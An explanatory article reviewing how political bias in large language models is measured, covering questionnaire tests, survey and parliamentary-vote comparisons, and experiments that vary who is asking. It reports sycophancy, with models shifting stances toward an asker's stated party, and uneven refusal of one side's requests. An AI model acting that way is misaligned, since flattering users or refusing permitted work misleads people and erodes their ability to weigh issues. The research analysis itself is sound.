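# Political bias in the outputs of large language models, and its effects on meaning and user agency

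## What political bias, meaning and agency refer to

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. People use them to ask about candidates and taxes, summarise disputes, and draft letters and speeches. Political bias, or slant, is a systematic tendency of a model's outputs to favour one political side. It can appear in an answer's position, wording or emphasis, or in how much help the model gives each side. Researchers study how to measure the slant, where it comes from and how it affects the people who read the answers.

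### How a chatbot produces a political answer

A language model generates an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Because of this randomness, the same question rarely gets exactly the same answer twice.

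Developers shape those probabilities in two main stages. In pretraining, they adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions fit a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. A pretrained model can fluently continue a party manifesto or a recipe, but it has no settled habit of answering questions. It acquires that habit in the second stage, training on human preferences. People compare candidate answers and mark the better one, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Bias can enter at either stage. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) note in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* that this is often unintentional but sometimes a deliberate attempt to steer the output. They add that, because of randomness, a model that is neutral on average can still produce a slanted answer on a given occasion.

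In a commercial chatbot, the model typically receives extra text alongside the user's question. This can include a system prompt (standing instructions the company writes to precede every conversation), material from the user's earlier chats, and web pages fetched by a search tool. The added text can change the answer even though the model stays the same. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) notes that even with memory switched off, a model can often see the user's full name, rough location and usage data. Little of this is added when programmers query a model through its API, the interface that gives direct access to it. Many tests of political bias use the API, so their results may not apply to commercial chatbots.

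### Four forms of political bias

Suppose a resident of a mid-sized city asks a chatbot whether the city should adopt rent control, a law that limits how much rent landlords may charge or how fast they may raise it.

The easiest kind of bias to see is in stance, the position a text expresses or implies. For example, a chatbot replies that a city should adopt rent control, and it always takes the same political side on other issues too.

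An answer can also be biased without taking a position, through framing, which means selecting and stressing some aspects of an issue to suggest a particular reading. For example, it might open with a retired bus driver facing a 30% rent increase, spend three paragraphs on eviction, and mention in its last line that some landlords object. Every sentence may be true, but an equally true answer could open with a builder who cancelled a block of flats.

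Covert bias is unequal treatment of matched topics from opposing sides. It is harder to spot because it is visible only to someone who compares the answers. For example, one user might ask for an opinion piece in favour of rent control and get 600 polished words, while another asks for a piece against it and gets a refusal, or 200 stiff words with a warning on top. Neither user sees the other's result, so neither has much reason to complain. Fisher and colleagues observe that refusing only one side's requests makes the system as a whole biased. Refusal can still look like the safe choice in any single conversation.

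Political slant can also vary with the user. For example, a woman who once told the chatbot that she organises tenants might get an answer that leans towards rent control, while a man who mentioned letting out two flats might get one that leans against it. Adapting answers through memory or account information is generally called personalisation. Researchers call it sycophancy when the answer shifts towards what the model infers the user believes or wants to hear. A test that averages over users will miss these slants if they cancel out, as when one answer leans one point towards tenants and another leans one point towards landlords.

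Each kind of bias has a different remedy and takes different evidence to detect. A single sentence can reveal a position, while framing shows only in a whole answer. Detecting unequal help requires comparing the responses to two matched requests. Detecting adaptation requires comparing responses to at least two users, or to one user with memory on and then off.

### Biased relative to what?

An answer can be called politically biased only relative to a reference point. Researchers use several reference points, which are inconsistent with one another.

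Suppose 70% of the invented city's residents want to freeze rents. One of its two parties backs the freeze, and the other wants no limit on rents. Suppose also that studies of similar cities find that rent limits keep existing tenants in their homes and reduce the number of flats for rent. The chatbot recommends letting rents rise by at most 5% a year, "as a fair compromise".

That answer looks unbiased when measured from the midpoint between the parties, but it leans towards landlords when measured from the average view of the public, because most residents want something stricter. The evidence doesn't support the word "fair", because the studies describe what limits do but cannot settle how much a current tenant's security should count against a newcomer's search for a flat. A standard of equal treatment can't be applied yet, since it concerns how the chatbot handles both sides and there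 is only one answer to look at. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check* describes how Anthropic, the company behind Claude, tests for equal treatment with thousands of paired prompts on opposing political positions.

If the chatbot instead reports both findings accurately and recommends nothing, its answer is about as good as possible by the standard of evidence. But if the party that wants the freeze denies that limits shrink supply, the answer matches its opponents' position on a disputed point, and a reader who expects the midpoint between the parties will call it biased. The opposite failure is to give a weak claim and a strong one equal space for the sake of balance. Fisher and colleagues list this as "both-sidesism", which misleads readers about which views are credible.

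They also reject the idea that the centre is neutral. Moderate views are political views, and declining to take part tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Whether a model could be neutral in some fuller sense is a separate dispute. The claim that a model "leans left" is incomplete without a reference point, because a model that sits exactly between two parties may be to the left of the public in one country and to the right of it in another.

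The standards also differ on whether a model should adapt to the user. Fisher and colleagues define several approximations to neutrality. One is "uniform neutrality" (M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L)), under which the model M should give roughly the same answer to question x whether it holds background information K or L about the user. Another, "reflective neutrality", would match each user with a model that shares the user's bias. Giving the tenant organiser and the landlord each an answer they agree with clearly violates uniform neutrality and is a fair illustration of reflective neutrality. Fisher and colleagues rate uniform neutrality high on fairness and low on user agency, and reflective neutrality the reverse. This is a real trade-off if agency means getting what one asks for, but it looks less like one if agency includes being able to find out that one is wrong.

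### Meaning, agency and persuasion

Meaning here is what a reader takes a response to say about an issue, including what it implies and what it leaves out. This can differ from the literal content. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools. A model that replies with the current share, 30%, has only stated a fact, but the reader may well take the figure as an endorsement. Someone who reads three paragraphs on eviction and one line on landlords will probably conclude that the case for rent control is strong, though no sentence in the answer makes that claim.

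User agency is a user's capacity to form, revise and act on political views for reasons the user can inspect and reject. Fisher and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean users' control and freedom to access the information they choose. The narrower sense explains what is wrong with a model's refusal to answer, but it works less well for a slanted summary, which withholds nothing the user asked for. For example, if a summary leaves out the argument that rent control might reduce the supply of flats, a user who has never heard that argument is free to ask about it but has no particular reason to do so.

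In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which changes minds by giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. For example, a chatbot that cites a real study of rents in another city and describes it correctly is persuading, but one that invents the study is manipulating. In a broader sense, manipulation also includes other ways of bypassing a person's judgment, such as using fear to keep them from reconsidering.

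Much political slant falls between the two. Each fact in an answer may be true and checkable, yet all of them may favor one side. The user can check each reason given but not how the reasons were selected. The selection may be an unplanned by-product of training, with nobody intending to deceive. "Manipulation" seems too strong a word for this, but it still harms the user's ability to weigh the issue.

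### How many people ask chatbots about politics

Simon doubts that persuasive chatbots will change as much as people fear, partly because getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. So it matters how many people ask chatbots political questions, and estimates vary widely.

The low figure comes from a survey of 5,273 adults by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, conducted from 12 to 18 October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% said they were using chatbots for information about those elections. The news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) puts the share at 11% of adults under 50 and 4% of older adults. Of the 8%, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check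 something they had heard or read, and 40% (about 3% of all adults) wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for.

The higher figure, 40%, comes from a report by the civic organisation NCoC and the Carter Center. The Algorithms+Elections Project compares it with the lower figure and attributes the difference to how the question is asked.

A gap of that size is less surprising than it looks, because small choices in a questionnaire, such as whether to count occasional use, change such numbers a lot. In an earlier Pew Research Center survey about news, *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 2% of adults got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely. The share who got news from chatbots is therefore 25% if "rarely" counts and 9% if it doesn't.

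Survey results also depend on how the question names the activity. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked adults whether they ever used chatbots "to get news", and 13% said they did. For "to search for information", the share was 42%. A person who used a chatbot to look up a senator's voting record might say no to the first and yes to the second. Counting only adults who use chatbots, instead of all adults, also roughly doubles the share who get news this way, from 13% to 27%.

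Some polls ask about plans instead of behaviour. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found that 15% of registered voters in May 2026 intended to seek political information from chatbots. Other polls ask about any past use, which should produce a higher number than Pew's question about current use, but the difference can be slight. In a 2026 poll with the Rainey Center, Anchor Change found that only 9% of voters had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or make a voting decision.

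The biggest difference is probably whether "AI" includes the summaries that search engines now place above their results. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that six in ten US adults say they read these summaries, while about half use chatbots. A survey question that includes search summaries and counts rare use could plausibly produce a figure of 40% without contradicting Pew's 8%. It would still miss people who read an AI summary about a candidate but think of that as googling.

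Records of conversations don't rely on users' memories, though they count queries rather than people. The political scientist Jonathan Nagler examined conversations with the chatbot Grok and a collection donated by ChatGPT users. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that between 5% and 18% of the queries were political, and that users asked for facts much more often than for judgments. Many of these queries, such as those about the date of an election, leave little room for slant, but questions about how a tariff affected prices leave much more.

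### Slanted text, noticed slant and changed opinion

Suppose the resident does ask about rent control, and the answer dwells on evictions. A researcher can show that the text is slanted by comparing it with one of the baselines above, without involving readers. To learn whether people notice the slant, the researcher has to show them the answer and ask. To learn whether the answer changes their opinions, the researcher has to randomly assign people to read either it or something else, then compare the two groups' views.

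Any of these findings can be true without the others. A landlord may notice the slant immediately and dismiss the whole answer. A newcomer with no view on housing may think the answer is balanced and end up supporting a freeze. Committed readers on both sides may find a text hostile even when it scores as even-handed. Testing a million answers for slant therefore doesn't measure how many votes those answers changed, and an experiment that shifts opinions with a deliberately slanted chatbot doesn't show whether the chatbots people ordinarily use are slanted.

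## Questionnaires, voting guides and parliamentary votes

The oldest way to measure a model's politics is to give it a test written for people. A researcher shows the model a statement such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", asks whether it agrees, and scores the reply as if a person had ticked a box. This takes little effort and produces a number that makes models easy to compare. The test measures only stance, and researchers disagree about how well it does so.

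### The Political Compass Test and voting guides

Researchers most often use the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions on subjects ranging from the economy to religion and sex. Respondents choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website turns the answers into two coordinates between −10 and +10, one running from the economic left to the right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. A person at (−4, −4) is moderately left-wing on economics and moderately libertarian on social questions.

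Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte published one of the first such studies of ChatGPT in January 2023. They relied mainly on Dutch and German voting advice applications, websites that match voters to parties by asking about a few dozen policies. They concluded that ChatGPT was pro-environmental and left-libertarian. *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (2023) describes this result as stable across changes of language, formality and question order. But Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) note in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that the model looked much more centrist when Hartmann and colleagues negated the propositions, although it stayed in the same quadrant of the compass.

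*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) reports the results of 11 political tests on 24 chat models, with each test run ten times per model between December 2023 and January 2024. The models' average position on the Political Compass Test was −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social one. They agreed more with the Democratic and Green parties than with the Republicans and Libertarians on a US voting guide, and more with Labour than with the Conservatives on its UK edition. But another of the tests, the Nolan Test, classified most of these models as centrist. Since the models were the same, the difference must come from that test's questions or scoring.

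Rozado also had trouble getting answers. On average, 11% of the replies were unusable. For GPT-4 the figure was 33%, mostly because it replied that it had no political preferences. When a reply was unusable, Rozado repeated the question, up to ten times.

Asking a model to describe its own politics gives a different result from giving it a questionnaire. In *Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025), ChatGPT placed itself on a left-right scale and then answered 16 questions on political economy. Its answers put it further left than it had placed itself, when compared with the answers Europeans gave to the same questions in a large social survey.

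### Comparing a model with survey respondents

The designers of the compass chose its zero point. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, instead used real people's answers as the reference point. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, with answers from 60 demographic groups in the United States. For each question, they measured the probability the model gave to each answer letter and compared this distribution with the distribution of answers within each group.

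To compare two spreads they used the Wasserstein distance. Imagine each spread as piles of sand sitting on the answer options. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where moving sand two options along costs twice as much as moving it one. For K ordered options, the version scaled to run from 0 to 1 is

W(P, Q) = [ |F_P(1) − F_Q(1)| + … + |F_P(K−1) − F_Q(K−1)| ] / (K − 1)

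Here F_P(k) is the fraction of P's answers that fall on option k or an earlier one. The distance is 0 when two groups' answers are distributed identically, and 1 when one group always chooses the first option and the other always chooses the last.

Suppose a survey asks how much cities should limit rents, and the answers come out as follows (all numbers invented).

| Answer | Model | Democrats | Republicans |
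|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| A fair amount | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Not much | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Not at all | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The model's cumulative shares over the first three options are 0.70, 0.90 and 1.00. For Democrats they are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95, so the gaps are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. These add up to 0.35, and dividing by 3 gives a distance of about 0.12. For Republicans the cumulative shares are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, the gaps add up to 1.60, and the distance is about 0.53, so the model is much closer to Democrats on this question. Santurkar and colleagues subtract each distance from 1 and average the results over all questions to get an alignment score, where 1 is a perfect match.

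They chose this measure because simpler ones ignore the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a measure that only counts overlap gives the same score to a model that always picks "a fair amount" and one that always picks "not at all", even though the first is nearly right and the second is as wrong as possible.

On this measure, a model can express one side's majority view every time and still match that side no better than a model that answers at random. In the example, a model that always answers "a great deal", the Democrats' most common answer, has a distance of 0.25 from Democrats. A model that picks at random is equally far from Democrats, and has a distance of only 0.17 from Republicans.

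Something like this probably happened in the early results. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained on human preferences, scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with very conservative people, so it leaned liberal. But ada, a much cruder OpenAI model without that training, scored between 0.79 and 0.82 with every ideological group, and it is unlikely to have modelled American opinion better. Santurkar and colleagues note that text-davinci-003 tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups, such as over 99% approval of Joe Biden. They also found that models with an overall liberal lean gave conservative answers on some topics, including religion.

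*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) uses both the questions and the distance in work on training models to match human answers, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) applies the distance to public opinion in Asia. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used survey questions more simply, to see which US party's positions a model favours. It tested 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East, released between April 2023 and September 2024, and found that most leaned centre-left or left.

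### Votes on real motions

Someone has to choose the questions for any questionnaire, and a voting guide has room for only a few dozen. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, January 2026) instead uses every motion a parliament voted on over several years. Models vote on 2,701 Dutch motions, 10,584 Norwegian ones and 2,480 Spanish ones. They are shown only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the preamble often argues for it. Models are told to vote for or against and say nothing else, though they may abstain on the Spanish motions.

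The models are old or small by 2026 standards. They include GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B, one model built for Norwegian and one built for Spanish.

To turn votes into a political position, Chen and colleagues use the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties on two scales. One is economic left and right. The other runs from green, alternative and libertarian values to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist ones, and covers issues such as immigration and civil liberties. The procedure has three steps:

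1. Collect how each party voted on every motion, together with its expert ratings.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the ratings from the votes, using parties only.
3. Feed in a model's votes and read off the ratings the regression predicts for it.

As a check, each party was left out in turn and its ratings were predicted from the others. Votes accounted for between 81% and 97% of the variation in the ratings. The method works well for parties, but it applies to language models only if they combine positions the way parties do. If a party wants higher taxes on wealth, its view of asylum is often predictable too, but the same may not be true of a model.

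In all three countries the models were in the centre or centre-left on economics. Their positions on cultural values varied by country, although the paper's summary describes them as liberal and progressive. In the Netherlands they scored about 5 to 6, near moderate or mildly traditional parties, while the progressive parties scored about 1 to 2. In Norway they were much closer to the progressive bloc, and in Spain they fell between the moderate left and the centre.

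A simpler comparison is how often a model votes the same way as each party. Agreement was highest with left-wing and green parties and lowest with parties such as the Dutch PVV, the Norwegian Progress Party and Spain's Vox. If a model tends to vote "for", it will agree most with the parties that support the most motions, whatever their politics, which could explain some of this pattern. Agreement rates alone can't separate this tendency from ideology.

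The most telling experiment is free of this problem, because it compares a model with itself. Chen and colleagues presented each motion again with a sentence attributing it to a party, and repeated this for every party in the parliament. The text of the motion stayed the same. Their index is the change in support, in percentage points:

EBI(x) = 100 × (share of motions supported when attributed to party x − share supported with no party named)

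If a model supports 60 of 100 anonymous motions but only 48 of the same motions when they are attributed to a party, that party's index is −12. Right-conservative and far-right parties had the clearest and most persistent negative values, including the Dutch VVD and PVV, Norway's Conservatives and Progress Party, and Spain's People's Party and Vox. GPT-4o mini showed this pattern strongly in all three countries. Llama 2 7B, however, supported more motions when almost any party was named, and Mistral 7B supported fewer for nearly every Norwegian party.

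A party's name carries information, and voters also use it to guess what a vaguely worded motion is for. This could justify a model's general sensitivity to party names, but it is a weaker explanation for why the penalty falls mostly on one side. It would also do little to reassure someone who asks a chatbot whether a particular party's housing bill is a good idea.

Chen and colleagues also reworded the voting instruction for the Dutch and Norwegian motions. The smaller models sometimes switched their votes and the GPT models rarely did, but the overall pattern remained.

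### Building the measure from political theory

Another response to the weaknesses of the Political Compass test is to define political bias before measuring it. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the view in political science that an ideology is a set of connected and stable ideas. On this view, a model that agrees with both a statement and its opposite has no ideology to measure, however confident it sounds.

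Their statements come from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. They also ran the Political Compass Test, which they criticise for its undocumented origins, loaded wording and irrelevant items, such as one on astrology. Each statement appears in three versions: the original, a paraphrase and a political opposite. They asked each version in ten ways, making 30 prompts per statement. With 89 statements, 11 models and three runs, this produced 88,110 responses. The models could answer freely in nine of the ten ways of asking, and a separate classifier labelled the replies.

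For each political side, the bias is the share of that side's statements the model agrees with minus the share it disagrees with. The total is

Bias = (Bias_right − Bias_left) / 2

and runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Say a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, which gives 0.5. It agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, which gives −0.3. Its total is (−0.3 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.4. A model that agrees with everything scores 1 for both sides and ends up at 0. That removes a habit of agreeing from the score, although it also means that a yes-man and a principled moderate look identical.

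No model came out clearly on the right. Models trained to follow instructions were further left than the versions without that training. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was close to the centre, while GPT-3.5 leaned clearly left, and the Political Compass test exaggerated GPT-3.5's lean compared with the World Values Survey. The wording of a statement also matters a lot. On welfare, GPT-3.5 agreed that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, which counts as a right-wing answer, and that the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, which counts as a left-wing one.

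More recent models give similar results on several tests. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues gave 26 models the Political Compass Test and two other online questionnaires, SapplyValues and 8Values, ten times each. The models date from late 2025 or earlier, and those the researchers placed on the compass include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. About 96% fell in the libertarian-left quadrant.

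Because the same models took all three tests, Sakhawat and colleagues could check whether scales with similar names measure similar things. The economic scales do, as scores on the compass had a correlation of about 0.9 with scores on the other two, where 1 is perfect agreement. The compass's social scale had almost no correlation (0.03) with the SapplyValues scale for attitudes to authority, but a correlation of 0.72 with that test's scale for cultural progressivism. A chatbot described in headlines as "libertarian" because of its compass score is therefore probably better described as "culturally progressive", and its answers may show no particular objection to a powerful state.

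### Forced answers, rewording and language

All of these scores depend on getting an answer, and many models don't readily give one. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 12 studies that had used the Political Compass Test on language models and found that 10 of the studies pushed the model to choose an option. In January 2024 they gave the test to 10 models without pushing them to choose. Both versions of GPT-4 gave no usable answers, and one version of GPT-3.5 gave only one. The model that answered most often, an early Mistral, still failed to choose an option for about a quarter of the propositions.

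They then read 100 of the unusable replies. Of these, 95 included an emphatic statement that the model couldn't have opinions, 63 included arguments for both sides, and only 6 were outright refusals. These replies might be perfectly good answers for a user, but the test has no category for them.

Pressing a model to choose an answer changes its response, and the amount of pressure needed varies. Röttger and colleagues began with "only answer with the label" and escalated to saying that the researcher would otherwise lose their job. GPT-4 still declined almost every time. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, and the Llama 2 models answered when given plain instructions but stopped when the prompt added consequences. If a model picks a side only when the prompt includes a made-up emergency, it's unclear what the choice shows about its normal behaviour.

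Small changes in wording also affected the results. When the prompt asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion of the propositions instead of asking how it "perceives" them, its score moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). That is farther than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the compass website's own 2020 chart. The score always stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant, but on 23 of the 62 propositions the model agreed under some phrasings and disagreed under others.

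When Röttger and colleagues asked the models for a short opinion piece or blog post instead of a multiple-choice answer, GPT-3.5 reversed its majority answer on 19 propositions and Mistral on 23, always from agreeing to disagreeing.

These were models from 2023, and newer ones could be steadier. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, September 2026) is the most thorough check so far. It tested eight models of different sizes from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, and averaged the results over 300 sampled combinations of language, instructions, answer labels, option order and other details. Most models still came out libertarian-left. But changing the language alone often moved a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and changing the phrasing of the instructions or the answer format moved it too.

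They also worked out the website's unpublished scoring method by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a formula to the results. Only 18 propositions affect the economic coordinate, while 43 affect the social one and one affects neither. Answering "strongly disagree" to every proposition gives a score of about (0, +4.4), which is noticeably authoritarian and roughly as far from the centre as Rozado's average model, but in the opposite direction. A model that always chose the first option listed would get this score whatever the propositions said.

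Answering at random gives an average position in the exact centre. The smallest Gemma model scored there, so Debevc and colleagues checked whether its answers were moderate or random by counting how many pointed towards the libertarian left. The share was 50%, as expected by chance. For the largest Gemma model it was about 70% on both axes, which is a real tendency, though about three in ten answers pointed the other way. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related problem, which is that a moderate average can hide strong positions on different issues that cancel out.

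Changing the answer format can shift results in different directions. In a smaller English-only comparison, Debevc and colleagues found that models came out somewhat further left on economics when they wrote a free answer before choosing an option than when they chose directly, although for ordinary chat the difference was within the margin of error. In the writing tasks set by Röttger and colleagues, about two thirds of the changes on economic questions went to the right. So no standard correction converts a multiple-choice score into a prediction about free text.

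Language can matter more when the question concerns a specific conflict. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, questioned nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 24 mostly international issues. They rephrased the questions, added arguments and translated them. The model's stance stayed the same throughout in 118 of the 216 pairings of model and issue. Translation changed the most stances, and in disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to side with the country whose language the prompt was in. Someone asking about the Aegean islands in Turkish could therefore get a different answer from someone asking in Greek. An average score across the compass's 62 general propositions would hide much of this variation.

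Sakhawat and colleagues also tested rewording, with seven models and ten phrasings adapted from Röttger and colleagues. Wording explained less than 2% of the variation in scores, while the choice of model explained over 90%. This is compatible with the evidence that rewording changes models' answers, since the percentages depend on how far apart the models are. If models typically differ by 2 points and rewording typically moves each of them by a quarter of a point, wording accounts for about 1.5% of the variation, because the calculation squares both numbers. The ranking of the models is then reliable, but the position of any one of them is still uncertain by a quarter of a point or more. Sakhawat and colleagues also did not vary the language or the order of the options, and their models are newer than the ones that swung so widely in 2024.

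### From a compass position to ordinary use

Surveys and parliamentary motions together give good evidence that chat models choose the left-wing or culturally progressive option more often than the opposite one when made to choose between political statements. This holds for models from several countries and companies, and a single badly designed test can't explain it because the methods agree. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the compass as a simplified but consistent basis for comparing many models.

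How far left the models lean is much less certain. The Political Compass dates from 2001, and Debevc and colleagues point out that its centre may not match the average view of any public today. The survey method compares a model with a real public, but only the one that took the survey.

It's also doubtful that the score predicts how a model behaves outside the test. Sakhawat and colleagues had their models rate the political slant of 1,063 news articles. The models recognised far-left articles more accurately than far-right ones, but a model's questionnaire scores didn't significantly predict its errors. The analysis covered only 26 models, most of them in the same corner of the compass, so it could easily have missed a moderate link. Debevc and colleagues instructed models to adopt political personas, which moved some of them by several points on the compass but had only modest effects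 on how they classified hate speech.

Both tasks involve sorting, but most people who ask a chatbot about politics want an explanation. Suppose one model ticks "agree" on rent control and then, when asked to explain the policy, gives a fair account of the evidence. Another refuses to tick anything, but its explanation is three paragraphs about evictions. The questionnaire records bias for the first model and a missing value for the second, although the second gives the user a more slanted explanation.

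Röttger and colleagues recommend making local claims, such as "GPT-3.5 agreed with most of these statements, in English, when told to pick an option," instead of global ones, such as "ChatGPT is left-wing." Their data can support the local claim. They suggest that someone worried about the opinion pieces a model writes should test those pieces.

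## Experiments that change who is asking

Researchers usually give a model a questionnaire without including any information about the person asking. Ordinary users reveal a good deal about themselves, sometimes by mentioning how they vote and more often through their choice of words. If a model's answers depend on such clues, its questionnaire score describes only how it answers when they are absent.

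To test whether a model's answers depend on who is asking, researchers hold the question fixed and change only the information the model has about the user. They might write three versions of a prompt asking whether cities should limit rents: one with no introduction, one from a self-described progressive and one from a self-described conservative. Repeating each version shows how much the answers vary by chance, and any difference beyond that comes from the introduction. This directly tests what Fisher and colleagues call uniform neutrality, under which background information about the user should make almost no difference.

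### Six models and two party labels

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, ran this experiment in April 2026 on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They first asked three sets of questions with no introduction: the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew Research Center quiz that sorts Americans into political types, and 1,540 Pew survey questions with separate results for Democrats and Republicans. They then repeated the first two sets, plus the 500 survey questions that most divide the parties, under six conditions. One introduction read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and another replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat". The two rounds produced 30,990 responses.

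When the person asking gave no introduction, all six models leaned left on all three sets. For the survey questions, Törnberg and Schimmel used the Wasserstein distance to decide whether each answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers. In a follow-up on the 30 most divisive questions, they also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

| Introduction | Questions answered closer to Democrats (range over six models) | Replies naming the Democratic answer as the one the asker wants |
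|---|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative label also moved five of the six models to the right of centre on the Political Compass Test. On a scale from −2 to +2, GPT-5 went from −1.07 to +0.47. Only GPT-4o stayed left of centre, moving from −1.12 to −0.50.

Measured by distance, the progressive label moved answers about one eighth as far as the conservative one, but this ratio exaggerates the difference because Törnberg and Schimmel measured leftward movement as a fall in the distance from Democrats. In the invented rent survey from the previous section, a model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "a great deal" are both 0.25 from Democrats. A model that switched from the first answer to the second would move left, but its distance from Democrats would stay the same.

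Counting questions gives a smaller contrast, with shifts of 10 to 17 percentage points for the progressive label and 28 to 62 for the conservative one. This comparison still doesn't account for the limited room to move left. A model that already sides with Democrats on 75% of questions can gain at most 25 points, and the progressive label typically produced about half or more of the possible gain.

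### Does the model imagine a left-leaning researcher?

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a prompt that doesn't say who is asking isn't neutral, because the model infers who the asker is and adapts its answers to that person. Their main evidence is the 75% in the table, which is close to the figure for an asker who claims to be progressive. When they asked models to describe the likely asker, 94% of 353 descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, usually because of the multiple-choice format. On this account, part of the left-wing lean in standard tests is sycophancy towards the academic that the model assumes is asking.

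Some of their other results fit this account poorly. The models placed the imagined asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the midpoint. The 75% could also have arisen because the prompt asked for the model's own answer as well, and a model inclined towards an answer may report that the asker wants it too.

In the most useful check, Törnberg and Schimmel replaced the academic asker with an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework, or a retiree with a survey from the mail. On the 30 most divisive questions, describing the asker as an ordinary American or a retiree moved answers to the right by about 0.03 in distance, and the student description made no real difference. The conservative Republican description moved them by 0.47. If the lean were mostly a response to a presumed left-leaning academic, the retiree description should have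 removed much of it. Törnberg and Schimmel call the default lean real and say they haven't shown that it would disappear under a neutral prompt.

### The correlation across models

Their second argument is that the models that leaned furthest left with no introduction moved furthest right for the conservative, with a correlation of 0.80. Törnberg and Schimmel reason that a model with a firm left-wing disposition should resist a conservative cue, so they read the correlation as a sign of accommodation.

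The correlation could easily arise in other ways. Suppose every model gives the answers of a typical Republican when it sees the conservative label. All six then finish in the same place, and the one that started furthest left has moved furthest. The correlation is 1, whether the models were flattering the user or playing a role. Törnberg and Schimmel say that limits at either end of the scale would also predict the pattern. The pattern counts against the idea that left-leaning models resist conservative cues, but it doesn't show why they move.

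There is also a problem of arithmetic. The shift is the final position minus the starting position, so the starting position appears in both of the quantities being compared. If B is a model's starting position and E its final one, with higher numbers further right, then

correlation(−B, E − B) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

when B and E are unrelated and equally spread out. A correlation of 0.80 is not far above that, and with six models the margin of error runs from roughly 0 to 0.98.

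Comparing the starting lean with the final position avoids the overlap. In Törnberg and Schimmel's published averages for the 30 most divisive questions, the lean correlates at 0.83 with the shift but at 0.55 with the final position. Without GPT-5, the correlation with the final position drops to 0.18. So the correlation with the shift adds very little to the finding that a party label moves all six models.

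### Flattery or role-play

The prompt "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" describes the asker, but a model could also take it as a request to answer the way a conservative Republican would. In that case, the experiment measures instruction-following more than sycophancy.

Törnberg and Schimmel reply that models attributed a Democratic preference to the asker even when the prompt had no label to obey, and that role-play wouldn't produce the correlation. The first reply concerns the prompt without a label, so it can't settle how models read the prompt with one. The second fails because perfect role-play would produce such a correlation. They concede that some instruction-following "almost certainly contributes". Their supplement contains a better reply. When the prompt introduced the asker as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, answers still moved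 to the right, though by less, even though this introduction doesn't sound like a request to play a part.

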